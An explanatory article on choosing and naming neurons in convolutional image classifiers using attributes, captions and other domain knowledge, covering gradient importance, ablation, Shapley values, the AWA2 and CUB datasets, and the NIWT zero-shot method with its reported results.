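# Choosing which neurons of a convolutional network to explain with attributes, captions and other domain knowledge

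## What does it mean to choose neurons by domain knowledge?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to classify images. It passes an image through a stack of layers, each containing many small pattern detectors called neurons or units. Training on labelled images determines what each neuron responds to, such as fur or wheels, without a programmer specifying it. Researchers who want to know why a network labelled a photograph "zebra" therefore often examine single neurons to see which images make them respond and how their responses affect the label. One layer can hold hundreds of neurons, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine.

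Unguided selection chooses neurons using only the network. It may take neurons at random, the most active ones, or the ones with the largest effect on the output. Guided selection adds domain knowledge, which means descriptions from outside the network, such as a caption for a photograph or a table in which the zebra has stripes and hooves. If zebras have stripes, neurons that respond to stripes are a sensible place to start explaining the zebra label. They may still be the wrong place, since a network could tell zebras from other animals by the dry grass behind them.

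### Channels, activation maps and class scores

Researchers in this area often test their methods on VGG-16, an image classifier that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman published in 2014. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means they slide a set of small filters across their input. Each filter is a block of numbers called weights. At each position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the input values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 filters.

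Each filter produces one channel of output. For a photograph of the standard size, the channel is a 14 × 14 grid of numbers called an activation map. A large number in the top left of the grid means that the filter's pattern fits the top left of the picture well. All 196 numbers come from the same filter, so it makes sense to treat the whole channel as one neuron, which responds to its pattern or mix of patterns wherever they occur in the picture. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels across its thirteen convolutional layers.

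Three fully connected layers follow, in which each neuron outputs a single number instead of a map. The final layer has one neuron for each class, and that neuron's output is the class score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Measures of neuron importance normally use the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "zebra" can rise merely because the score of "horse" has fallen.

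Much of the work concentrates on conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) give the usual reason in *Grad-CAM*, which presents a method for showing which parts of an image support a class. Later layers capture more object-like patterns than early ones, but the fully connected layers don't preserve where in the image a pattern lies. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expect the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise.

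### Kinds of domain knowledge

An attribute is a named property with a value for each class or each image. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) released Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), one of the two attribute datasets that matter most here. It has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 100 of moles to 1,645 of horses, and 85 attributes for each kind. Each attribute has both yes-or-no and graded values. Xian and colleagues used the graded values in their tests because earlier work had found the yes-or-no values weaker.

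The attribute values are much older than the photographs. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that distributes the dataset, traces them to work that the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues published in 1991. According to *Towards Visual Explainable Active Learning for Zero-Shot Classification* (2021), they come from an experiment on how people judge the similarity of animals. That origin helps explain some of the odd attributes. Mensink's *Learning using attributes* reproduces the list, which includes stripes, hooves, flippers and tusks, but also "timid", "smart", "nocturnal" and "newworld". A photograph cannot show that an animal is timid, although small furry animals may be timid more often than large ones.

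The values also describe a kind of animal rather than the individual animal in the picture. *VL-Taboo* (2022) points out that AWA2 lists the rabbit as black, white, brown and gray, while an actual rabbit usually has one or two of those colours. It is hard to tell how much harm this imprecision does. In one worked scenario in *Towards Visual Explainable Active Learning for Zero-Shot Classification*, a user builds a new table of only 15 visible attributes and reaches 71.0% test accuracy, against 57.1% for a baseline method with all 85. This result comes from a single session with a different tool, so it is far from conclusive, but it fits the suspicion that a good part of the table is noise to an image classifier.

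The other main dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Its vocabulary, taken from an online tool for identifying birds, has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The belly colour group, for example, has 15 options. Each attribute pairs a feature with a value, as in "has head pattern: crested". Crowd workers labelled the attributes in each photograph separately, whereas AWA2 has no attribute labels for individual photographs. A second table gives the probability that a photograph of a given species shows each attribute. Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels like these contain more error and more personal judgement than species labels.

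Captions are less structured than attributes. For *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write ten one-sentence captions for every CUB photograph. Each caption had to describe the bird's appearance in at least ten words, without mentioning the species, the background or what the bird was doing. A typical caption is "This is a large black bird with a pointy black beak." The attribute table covers the same 312 questions for every bird, whereas a caption records what one person noticed in one picture. Reed and colleagues found that the captions were almost always accurate but varied in how much they covered, so identifying a species might take several.

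Labelled regions show where a concept appears in an image. For CUB, five workers marked each of 15 body parts in each photograph, and the dataset records the median of their positions. Other datasets outline whole objects pixel by pixel, and Network Dissection, a 2017 method, compares such outlines with activation maps. Unlike attributes and captions, labelled regions let researchers check whether a neuron's activation map is high at the red crown itself or merely somewhere in photographs of birds with red crowns.

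A concept hierarchy records which concepts are kinds of other concepts. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, takes its hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words. CUB's species also have one, since each belongs to a genus, a family and an order. A hierarchy can supply a name for a neuron that responds to all woodpeckers rather than to one species. It also gives a measure of distance between classes. Xian and colleagues used this distance to select 1,509 ImageNet classes within two steps of the 1,000 that most networks train on, and 7,678 within three.

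None of this comes free. The survey *Knowledge-aware Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) rates hand-made attributes as accurate but very costly.

Researchers mostly use AWA2 and CUB to test zero-shot learning, the task of recognising classes from descriptions, with no training images of them. Classes with training images are "seen" and the rest are "unseen". AWA2 has 40 seen and 10 unseen classes, and CUB has 150 and 50. However, most networks have already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes before anyone applies them to animals or birds. Xian and colleagues found that these classes included six of the ten animals that researchers had usually held out as unseen, including the giant panda and the leopard. They drew up new divisions without the overlap, and on AWA2 the accuracy of one widely used method fell from 80.3% to 62.5%. Some of that fall may be because the new unseen animals are harder to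 recognise, though Xian and colleagues did see higher accuracy on the overlapping classes for every method. Caltech also warns users of CUB that some of its photographs are in ImageNet. If a network has trained on leopards, its neurons may already be suited to recognising them, and less of its accuracy can then be attributed to the description.

### Importance and meaning

A neuron's importance is how much it affects a chosen output, usually the score of one class. Its meaning here is the nameable concept it responds to, if there is one. The two are easy to confuse, and a toy case shows why they should be kept separate.

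Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, describe the red-bellied woodpecker as a small, round bird with a white breast, a red crown and spotted wings. Imagine a network with just four neurons. Its score for this woodpecker is 0.5 times the total activation of neuron A plus 0.8 times the total activation of neuron C. Neurons B and D feed only into the scores of other birds. On one photograph the figures might be these:

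| Neuron | Responds to | Total activation | Weight in the woodpecker score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red crowns | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | spotted wings | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | nothing anyone can name | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| D | nothing anyone can name | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by the description gives neurons A and B, while choosing by the score gives C and A. Neuron B is the most active of the four and responds to exactly what the description mentions, yet the woodpecker score would still be 4.4 without it. This could happen if the other woodpeckers in the dataset also have spotted wings, since the spots then wouldn't help tell them apart. Neuron C supplies more than half of the score, but the description doesn't mention what it responds to.

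A guided method can look for neurons that are important to a class score or for neurons that match a concept. *Choose Your Neuron* introduced Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT), which uses descriptions to predict importance. Network Dissection measures how well a neuron matches a concept, but a good match does not show that the neuron affects any class score.

### Measuring importance from the network alone

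The cheapest common measure comes from Grad-CAM, and NIWT borrows it. It rests on the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as one activation changes. Write $o_c$ for the score of class $c$, and $a^n_{ij}$ for the activation of neuron $n$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The importance of the neuron for the class is the average gradient over the map:

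$$\alpha^n_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\frac{\partial o_c}{\partial a^n_{ij}}$$

If a map had only four positions, with gradients 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, the neuron's importance would be their average, 0.1. Because this is positive, a slight increase in activation across the whole map would raise the class score. In conv5_3, the average covers 196 positions. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the importance of every neuron for one class and one image. Grad-CAM then multiplies each activation map by its neuron's importance, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero, which produces a heat map of the regions that support the class.

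Because the gradients are averaged over positions, a neuron with gradients 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 gets an importance of zero, although the class score is sensitive to it at every position. The gradient also measures how sensitive the score is to a neuron, not how much the neuron contributed to the score. In the woodpecker network, the importances are 0.5, 0, 0.8 and 0, the same as the weights, so neuron C would still have an importance of 0.8 on a photograph where it was inactive and added nothing.

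The measure ranks neurons similarly for images of the same class, which makes it attractive for work with class descriptions. In the NIWT paper, Selvaraju and colleagues computed it for conv5_3 of a VGG-16 trained on AWA2, using 10,000 random images. The importance rankings of two images had an average correlation of 0.817 when the images came from the same class and 0.076 when they came from different classes. It is therefore reasonable to speak of the important neurons for a class and not only for one photograph. However, this consistency does not show that the rankings are accurate. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heat maps with the change in class score when they covered patches of the image. The rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254, which is modest but higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of the rival methods. That test concerned regions of the image,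 so it gives little evidence about whether the ranking of single neurons is right.

Ablation is more direct. The researcher sets a neuron's output to zero, runs the test images again and records how much accuracy the network loses. This measures the effect of an actual change, whereas the gradient only extrapolates from a tiny one, but it requires a separate run through the test images for every neuron. The result also depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or per class. If zeroing a neuron cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 20% in a network with 1,000 equally common classes, and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points, so a neuron that is vital to one class looks useless. Part of the accuracy loss may also come from giving later layers input unlike anything in training, since a normally active channel never outputs zero everywhere.

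Ablating one neuron at a time also underestimates the importance of neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose a network reaches 90% accuracy if neuron X or neuron Y is working, and 50% if neither is. Removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 90%, because the other still works. Ablation therefore gives both a score of zero, though the network needs at least one of them to reach 90%.

The Shapley value deals with this case. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all neurons under study, and let $v(G)$ be the accuracy when only the neurons in group $G$ are working and the rest output zero. The Shapley value of neuron $n$ is

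$$\phi_n = \sum_{G \subseteq N \setminus \{n\}} \frac{|G|!\,(|N|-|G|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(G \cup \{n\}) - v(G)\bigr]$$

If all neurons start switched off and are then switched on one by one, the Shapley value of neuron $n$ is the rise in accuracy when $n$ is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, X is switched on before Y in half of the orders and raises accuracy by 40 points. In the other half, Y is already on and X adds nothing, so X's value is 20 points. Y's value is also 20 points, and the two values add up to the full 40.

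Calculating the value exactly would take too much computation, since a layer with 512 neurons has 2<sup>512</sup> possible groups. In practice, people estimate it from a sample of random orders. Large parts of the layer are switched off in most of those runs, so unnatural inputs are a bigger worry than with ablation. Conductance, another unguided score, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

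### Starting from a class, a concept or a neuron

The result of using domain knowledge depends on the starting point. NIWT starts from a description of a class and predicts a profile, which lists the importance of each neuron in the layer. It learns the link between descriptions and profiles from seen classes and then applies it to unseen ones, so it can choose neurons for a new bird species without a photograph of that species.

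Other work starts from a concept, such as "red crown", and looks for the neurons that respond to it. This requires images annotated with the concept and produces a ranking of neurons by how well they fit it. Several neurons may fit about equally well, and one will rank first even if none fits.

Researchers can also start from a neuron and look for its name. At first, crowd workers did this by looking at the images that made a neuron respond and writing down what they saw. Selvaraju and colleagues object that this work has to be repeated for every newly trained network, which makes it expensive and impractical. They instead learn the NIWT link in reverse, from importances to attributes. To name a neuron, they feed this reverse mapping a list with a one for that neuron and a zero for all the others, and use the attribute with the highest score as the name.

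Searching for neurons that respond to a concept can give different results from searching for a name for each neuron. Suppose five neurons respond to red crowns, and the fifth also responds to red berries. A search for "red crown" finds all five, but a search for names labels the fifth neuron "red crown" and leaves out the berries. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, and a method that allows only one name per neuron misdescribes them all.

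### Reasons to select at all

The simplest reason to choose among neurons is that examining all of them takes too long. At five minutes a channel, a person would need about 43 hours to examine conv5_3 and about 350 hours for all the convolutional layers of VGG-16, and would have to start over after retraining. A computer can score all the neurons quickly, but a person still has to read the explanation, which limits how many neurons it can include. The worked examples in *Choose Your Neuron* show three neurons per image.

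Choosing neurons by gradient alone can also produce redundant explanations. If twenty channels respond to much the same yellow patches, the ten with the largest gradients may all show the same thing. Attributes can help spread the choice across different features, for instance by taking the best neuron for the throat, then the best for the wing. This makes the explanation more varied, but it is a better explanation only if the extra neurons affect the score.

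Some neurons have no clear function. A procedure that takes the highest-scoring attribute still gives them a name from its list, however poor the fit. CUB's list contains only bird features, so a neuron that responds to blurred branches will be named after a bird feature. Selvaraju and colleagues show milder errors, in which the activation maps of named neurons cover a yellowish area of the picture but miss the body part in question. A reader who saw only the names could not notice such errors. Selection can guard against them by setting a minimum quality of match and leaving neurons that fall below it unnamed, though this may exclude many of the 512 channels.

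## How can attributes and captions be mapped to neurons?

Selvaraju and colleagues designed NIWT to recognise classes that have no training images, and it ranks neurons as a step towards this. It predicts from a description which neurons should matter for an unseen class, then builds a classifier that relies on them.

### Generalized zero-shot learning

Let $S$ be the set of seen classes and $U$ the set of unseen classes. Every class $c$ in either set has a description $\mathbf{k}_c$, which is a list of numbers such as the 85 graded attribute values of an animal. The training photographs show only seen classes. Generalized zero-shot learning is the task of learning, from these photographs and descriptions, a function

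$$f: X \to S \cup U$$

that assigns any image in the set $X$ of possible images to a class from either set.

Earlier tests let a method choose only among the unseen classes, which on AWA2 would have meant ten animals instead of fifty. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) argue in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* that this is unrealistic, because the seen classes are often the most common in the world and will continue to appear. They tested several existing methods with all the classes as possible answers. On an earlier version of the animal dataset, the best method had recognised 73.4% of the photographs of unseen animals when it could choose only among unseen animals. When the seen animals were also possible answers, it recognised 0.4%, while its accuracy on seen animals stayed at 81.0%. On CUB, the same method's accuracy on unseen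 classes fell from 54.4% to 13.2%.

Nearly all of the errors placed an unseen animal in a seen class. Chao and colleagues explain that the seen classes tend to get higher scores, because their classifiers never had to reject a photograph of an unseen class during training. Their remedy is to subtract a constant $\gamma$ from every seen-class score before picking the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, S \cup U} \bigl(o_c(x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[c \in S]\bigr)$$

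Here $o_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, and $\mathbb{1}[c \in S]$ is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. With $\gamma = 0$ the bias remains, and with a very large $\gamma$ the model never predicts a seen class. NIWT has no such constant and is instead designed to give the unseen classes scores of a suitable size when it builds their classifiers.

An ordinary average would hide a failure like the one above. Xian and colleagues first average accuracy over classes, so that 1,645 horses do not outweigh 100 moles, and then combine the seen accuracy $A_S$ and the unseen accuracy $A_U$ in a harmonic mean:

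$$H = \frac{2\,A_S\,A_U}{A_S + A_U}$$

The ordinary average of 81.0 and 0.4 is 40.7, but their harmonic mean is 0.8. Selvaraju and colleagues report NIWT's accuracy in this form.

### Importance vectors for the seen classes

NIWT starts from a network that has already trained on ImageNet, such as VGG-16, and trains it further on photographs of the seen classes. It then takes one layer with $N$ neurons and, for each training photograph $x$ of class $c$, collects the average gradients of that class's score into an importance vector:

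$$\mathbf{a}_c(x) = \bigl(\alpha^1_c(x), \ldots, \alpha^N_c(x)\bigr)$$

In conv5_3 the vector has 512 entries, one per channel.

Selvaraju and colleagues argue against the simpler design of mapping descriptions to activations because activations vary too much within a class. A bird, for example, can appear anywhere in the picture and in any pose. Many zero-shot methods avoid this problem by using the network's last features, but Selvaraju and colleagues think these features have already merged the separate concepts that a description mentions. Neuron importances in a convolutional layer may avoid both problems. Their rank correlation is 0.817 within a class and 0.076 between classes, so each class has a fairly stable profile of its own. This stability matters because a single description of a zebra could not predict unrelated rankings for two zebra photographs.

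Part of this stability may come from VGG-16 replacing negative values with zero. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the layers after conv5_3 act as a linear function, which has the same gradient everywhere. Two photographs that activate the same later neurons therefore give identical importance vectors. Selvaraju and colleagues cite earlier work which found that photographs of the same class differ less in which neurons they activate than photographs of different classes.

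### From a description to a ranking of neurons

The next task is to predict importance vectors from descriptions. NIWT uses a linear map, a table of numbers $W_{K \to a}$ with one row per neuron and one column per attribute. The predicted importance vector for class $c$ is

$$\mathbf{a}_c = W_{K \to a}\,\mathbf{k}_c$$

Each column holds the importances that one attribute contributes, and the map adds up the columns in proportion to the attribute values. Take a layer with three neurons and a vocabulary of two attributes. Suppose training has given "red crown" the column (0.8, 0.1, 0) and "white breast" the column (0, 0.2, 0.9). A new species has the description (1, 0.5), because its crown is always red and its breast is white in about half of the photographs. The prediction is

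$$1 \times (0.8,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 0.5 \times (0,\ 0.2,\ 0.9) = (0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.45)$$

Neuron 1 ranks first, neuron 3 second and neuron 2 last. This is a pure case of guided selection because the ranking required no photograph of the species. A person could also look only at the "red crown" column and start with neuron 1, which has the largest entry.

To learn the columns, NIWT compares predicted and observed importances on the seen classes. For a training photograph $x$ of class $c$, the loss is

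$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{(W_{K \to a}\,\mathbf{k}_c) \cdot \mathbf{a}_c(x)}{\lVert W_{K \to a}\,\mathbf{k}_c \rVert\; \lVert \mathbf{a}_c(x) \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss depends only on the relative sizes of the importances. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the photograph had the importances (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), the cosine with the prediction above would be 0.973 and the loss 0.027.

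In Xian and colleagues' division of CUB, the seen species have 7,057 training photographs, and each one gives an importance vector. But all photographs of a species share one description, so the map is trained on at most 150 different inputs. For a given species, the best it can do is predict roughly the average direction of that species' importance vectors. For conv5_3 and 312 attributes, the map contains 159,744 numbers, and 150 descriptions are too few to determine them all.

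Selvaraju and colleagues kept five seen classes out of this training and stopped when the predicted rankings for those classes agreed best with the observed ones. The average rank correlation was then between 0.2 and 0.5. For a sense of scale, suppose a map ranks five neurons from 1 to 5 and their true ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The usual formula, which uses the squared differences $d^2$ between the ranks of $n$ neurons, gives

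$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{120} = 0.3$$

The top three neurons on this list include two of the three most important neurons and the least important one.

The predictions are better than chance but much less accurate than an importance vector copied from another photograph of the same animal, which would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual one. Most of the error therefore seems to come from mapping descriptions to importance rather than from differences between photographs. The figures may slightly overstate performance on unseen classes, because Selvaraju and colleagues chose the stopping point using the same five classes, and the network itself had trained on photographs of them. A correlation over a whole layer also doesn't show how well a map identifies the most important neurons. A map could rank 500 middling neurons badly and still find the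 three that matter most, or rank the 500 well and miss those three.

A linear map also cannot represent how an attribute's usefulness depends on the other classes, as with the spotted wings in the woodpecker example. "Red crown" adds the same column to the prediction whether the bird is a woodpecker or a sparrow, and "spotted wings" can only get a compromise that suits the seen classes on average.

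### Captions as input

The map needs a fixed-length list of numbers for each class, but captions vary in length. Selvaraju and colleagues convert them with word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar lists. NIWT averages these lists over a class's captions and uses the average in place of the attribute values in $\mathbf{k}_c$, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

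Averaging discards word order. "A red crown and a white breast" and "a white crown and a red breast" describe different birds but have the same average because they contain the same words. CUB has about 59 photographs per species and ten captions per photograph, so each average covers nearly 600 sentences. Many of these sentences probably share words such as "bird" and "with", which likely makes the averages of different species similar. Captions gave lower accuracy than attributes in the NIWT experiments, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest simple averaging as a possible reason.

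Captions also make the columns of the map harder to interpret. Each column corresponds to an unnamed position in the word2vec lists instead of a readable attribute such as "red crown" or "white breast". The map can still rank neurons for a species, but its columns no longer link single neurons to single properties.

The network isn't trained on CUB's unseen classes, but crowd workers looked at photographs of those classes to write the captions and label the attributes. A field guide might describe a rare bird similarly, but its description would match the test pictures less closely. This concern doesn't apply to AWA2, because its attribute values are older than its photographs.

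### Fitting a classifier to the predicted importances

A ranking of neurons can't classify images of the new species by itself, because the network has no output for that species. NIWT therefore adds an output to the final layer, with a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_c$. In VGG-16 this list has 4,096 entries, one for each neuron in the previous layer. The weights start as random numbers with the same mean and spread as the weights of the seen classes, so the scores they produce are meaningless at first. NIWT then adjusts the weights until the observed importances for the new class match those predicted from the description, and leaves the older layers unchanged.

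A little algebra shows why this can work. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the outputs $h_k$ of the layer before the last, plus a constant. The observed importance of neuron $n$ is therefore also a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\alpha}^n_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\; g^n_k(x), \qquad g^n_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a^n_{ij}}$$

The quantities $g^n_k(x)$ depend on the image and on the older layers, while the class affects the importances only through its weights. NIWT can therefore calculate how important each neuron is to the new woodpecker's score on any image, even one of a truck, and doubling all the weights doubles all the importances.

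The loss for the new class again compares directions and adds a penalty:

$$\text{loss}_c = \bigl(1 - \cos\theta_c\bigr) + \lambda\, \lVert \mathbf{w}_c - \overline{\mathbf{w}}_S \rVert$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the angle between the vectors of observed and predicted importances, $\overline{\mathbf{w}}_S$ holds the average weights of the seen classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since importances are already gradients, adjusting the weights requires the gradient of a gradient, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that this takes fairly little computation because each new class has few weights.

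In the three-neuron example, the prediction was (0.8, 0.2, 0.45). Suppose the random starting weights give the new woodpecker the importances (0.3, 0.6, 0.4). The cosine is then 0.736, and the loss without the penalty is 0.264. After some adjustment, the importances might be (0.4, 0.1, 0.225). These are exactly half the predicted values, but the cosine is 1 and this loss is zero, just as they would be for (0.8, 0.2, 0.45) itself.

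This difference strongly affects classification. Suppose a photograph of a woodpecker scores 6 for woodpecker and 5 for the nearest seen species. If all the woodpecker's weights are half as large, its score drops to 3, ignoring the constant, and the photograph is classified as the seen species. Weights that are too large cause the opposite error. A photograph of a sparrow, a seen species, might score 2 for woodpecker and 5 for sparrow. If the woodpecker's weights are three times as large, its score rises to 6 and the sparrow is classified as a woodpecker. The penalty is meant to prevent both errors by keeping the new weights near those of the seen classes.

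On AWA2 with VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the penalty the new weights were somewhat too small, and accuracy on unseen animals was 33.9%. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ it rose to 41.3%, while accuracy on the seen animals fell by about 3 percentage points. Above $10^{-4}$ the penalty overwhelmed the rest of the loss, and the network learned little about the new classes. Such a small $\lambda$ is enough because the cosine term stays constant when all the weights grow or shrink together, so even a weak penalty determines their size.

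The penalty is imprecise, though, because it pulls the new weights towards one particular vector, which affects their direction as well as their size. A strong penalty makes every new class resemble the average seen class. The average vector is also usually shorter than the vectors being averaged. If one seen class had the weights (3, 1) and another (−1, 3), each would have length 3.16, but their average, (1, 2), has length 2.24. A penalty on the difference in length alone would address the problem of scale more directly.

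NIWT computes the observed importances by passing random ImageNet images through the network. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend at least 3,000 images in the instructions for their code. The map was learned from importances on photographs of the class in question, but the fitting applies its predictions to photographs of anything. Selvaraju and colleagues report that importances depend only weakly on the image, and that some learning takes place even with random noise as input. Accuracy improved when the images were photographs of seen birds, though, so the choice of image does matter.

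They also checked whether the fitting can succeed when the importances are right. They discarded the final weights of a VGG-16 for the 40 seen animals and tried to recover them from the true importance vectors. The recovery was exact. They then added noise to the vectors:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_c = \mathbf{a}_c + \varepsilon\,\overline{\lVert \mathbf{a}_c \rVert}_1\, \mathbf{z}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and the term with the bar is the average size of the importance vectors. Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, accuracy on the seen animals fell only slightly. Exact recovery is good evidence that importances in this layer contain enough information to fix a classifier. The tolerance of noise is less reassuring than it sounds. Noise ten times as large as the signal would drown any single vector, so the fitting presumably succeeded because the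 errors in many noisy vectors cancelled out. Errors in the map don't cancel in this way. An unseen class has one description and therefore one predicted vector, and any mistake in it is the same for every image.

### Predicting the weights directly

If the aim is only to classify, a map could go directly from descriptions to final weights, without predicting importances first. NIWT does this when it takes its importances from fc7, the layer just before the last. The gradient of the class score with respect to each fc7 neuron is that neuron's weight, so predicting importances is the same as predicting weights. In Selvaraju and colleagues' test on AWA2, this version had a harmonic mean of 1%, which means that it had learned almost nothing about the unseen classes. They had expected direct prediction of the weights to do badly, but they add that a linear map may be too simple for it.

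Later work supports that second explanation. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (Christensen, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) introduces ICIS, which predicts the final weights of unseen classes directly from descriptions, without using images, and reports strong results on CUB and AWA2. On CUB, ICIS learns from 150 pairs, each containing a species' description and the weights an ordinary classifier has already learned for that species. Small neural networks replace the linear map. One pair of networks turns descriptions into a shared code and back, and another does the same for weights. The networks are trained to rebuild each description and each set of weights from its own code, and to produce either one from the other. These extra tasks help keep the networks from fitting the 150 pairs so closely that they fail on new descriptions.

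ICIS also measures error by the cosine, but its training objective has no separate penalty on scale. Christensen and colleagues found that ignoring scale reduced the usual bias towards seen classes, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues needed the penalty to get good accuracy on unseen classes. The two methods differ in too many other ways to tell which choice is better in general.

NIWT's map is one of several ways to choose neurons. ICIS produces a classifier rather than a ranking of convolutional channels, but one backward pass would give the importance of every channel to that classifier. Like NIWT's, this ranking would start from a description and need no photograph of the class in training. NIWT's map also has a column for each attribute, which connects "red crown" to particular channels before any classifier exists.

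### From importances back to attributes

To explain decisions in words, Selvaraju and colleagues train a map in the other direction. It takes an importance vector and returns a score for every attribute:

$$\hat{\mathbf{k}} = W_{a \to K}\,\mathbf{a}_c(x)$$

The explanation for a given photograph and predicted class consists of the highest-scoring attributes. In a later workshop version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use the top five. For a yellow-headed blackbird, these include a yellow throat, a black wing and a black eye.

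Naming neuron $n$ uses the same map, with a one-hot vector (a one in position $n$ and zeros elsewhere) as the input. Multiplying the map by this vector simply picks out its $n$th column, so the name is the attribute with the largest entry there:

$$\text{name}(n) = \arg\max_m\; [W_{a \to K}]_{mn}$$

For the three neurons, suppose the backward map gives "red crown" the row (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) and "white breast" the row (0.1, 0.2, 0.8). With the importance vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.45), "red crown" scores 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.825 and "white breast" scores 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.48, so "red crown" comes first in the explanation. Neuron 1 is named "red crown" and neuron 3 "white breast". Neuron 2 is also named "red crown", but only narrowly, because its entries are 0.3 and 0.2.

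In the forward map, however, neuron 2 had an importance of 0.1 for "red crown" and 0.2 for "white breast". The two maps are inconsistent for this neuron, which can happen because Selvaraju and colleagues train them separately and neither is the mathematical inverse of the other. As a result, a neuron chosen for "white breast" can be named "red crown". Comparing the two maps would be an easy way to find unreliable names.

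The backward map is also trained on importance vectors in which many neurons matter at once, some of them negatively, so a one-hot vector is unlike any of its training inputs. The column for one neuron gives the change in attribute scores as that neuron's importance changes and all the others stay fixed. If two neurons are always important to the same classes, it is impossible to tell from the training data which of them accounts for the attribute scores.

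More seriously, the naming procedure takes no account of what makes the neuron respond. A channel that responds to open water, for example, would probably be important to the scores of gulls and albatrosses, which people often photograph at sea. The backward map would then associate the channel's importance with the attributes of seabirds, and the channel could be named "hooked seabird bill". The name describes the classes that the neuron helps to recognise, which is not necessarily what it detects. A person has to look at the activation map to find out what it detects, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues print activation maps beside the names.

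In the workshop version's printed examples, the number given to each named neuron must identify an attribute, although it looks like a channel number. All sixteen different numbers in the figure match the attributes' positions, counting from zero, in the copy of CUB's attribute list that jayelm (2019) posted on GitHub. For example, "black eye" is 145 and "yellow throat" is 126 in both. This may be only a labelling slip, but readers cannot tell from the figure which channels the activation maps belong to.

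### Which steps select and which only name

| Operation | Starts from | Produces | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | a photograph and a class score | observed importances | selects neurons without domain knowledge |
| Forward map | a class description | predicted importances | selects neurons with domain knowledge |
| Weight fitting | predicted importances and any images | a classifier for an unseen class | makes the predicted neurons matter |
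| Backward map | observed importances | attribute scores | describes a decision in words |
| Backward map with a one-hot vector | one neuron | one attribute | names the neuron |

Only the forward map uses a description to decide which neurons to look at. The worked examples in the NIWT paper instead show the three neurons with high observed importance for the class and then attach names to them. For a seen class, the gradient alone determines which neurons are shown, and domain knowledge supplies only their names.

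For an unseen class, the observed importances reflect the description because NIWT fitted the weights to make them do so. If the map predicts from a woodpecker's description that neuron 1 matters, NIWT searches for weights that make neuron 1 matter. Agreement between the description and the important neurons is therefore partly a product of the method, so it isn't independent evidence that the map identified the right neurons. Getting that evidence would require training a classifier on real photographs of the woodpecker and checking whether it relies on the same neurons.

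## What did the zero-shot experiments show?

In 2018, NIWT did best with attributes as the descriptions and a VGG-16 trained further on the seen classes. Selvaraju and colleagues report a harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy (H) of 48.1% on AWA2 and 37.0% on CUB, and describe both results as the state of the art. On AWA2, the network correctly classified 75.5% of photographs of seen animals and 35.3% of photographs of unseen ones. On CUB, the figures were 44.9% and 31.5%.

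### Eight comparisons with older methods

The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-101, a deeper convolutional network from 2015. In a fine-tuned network every layer trains further on the seen classes, whereas in a fixed network only the final layer does. NIWT had two rivals. ALE learns to score how well an image's features fit a class's attributes, and Deep Embed maps descriptions into the space of image features and compares them there. Two networks, two ways of training and two datasets make eight comparisons, with these values of H:

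| Dataset | Network | Training | ALE | Deep Embed | NIWT with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | VGG-16 | fine-tuned | 28.5 | 38.2 | 48.1 |
| AWA2 | VGG-16 | fixed | 29.5 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| AWA2 | ResNet-101 | fine-tuned | 34.9 | 31.6 | 40.5 |
| AWA2 | ResNet-101 | fixed | 33.8 | 42.3 | 27.5 |
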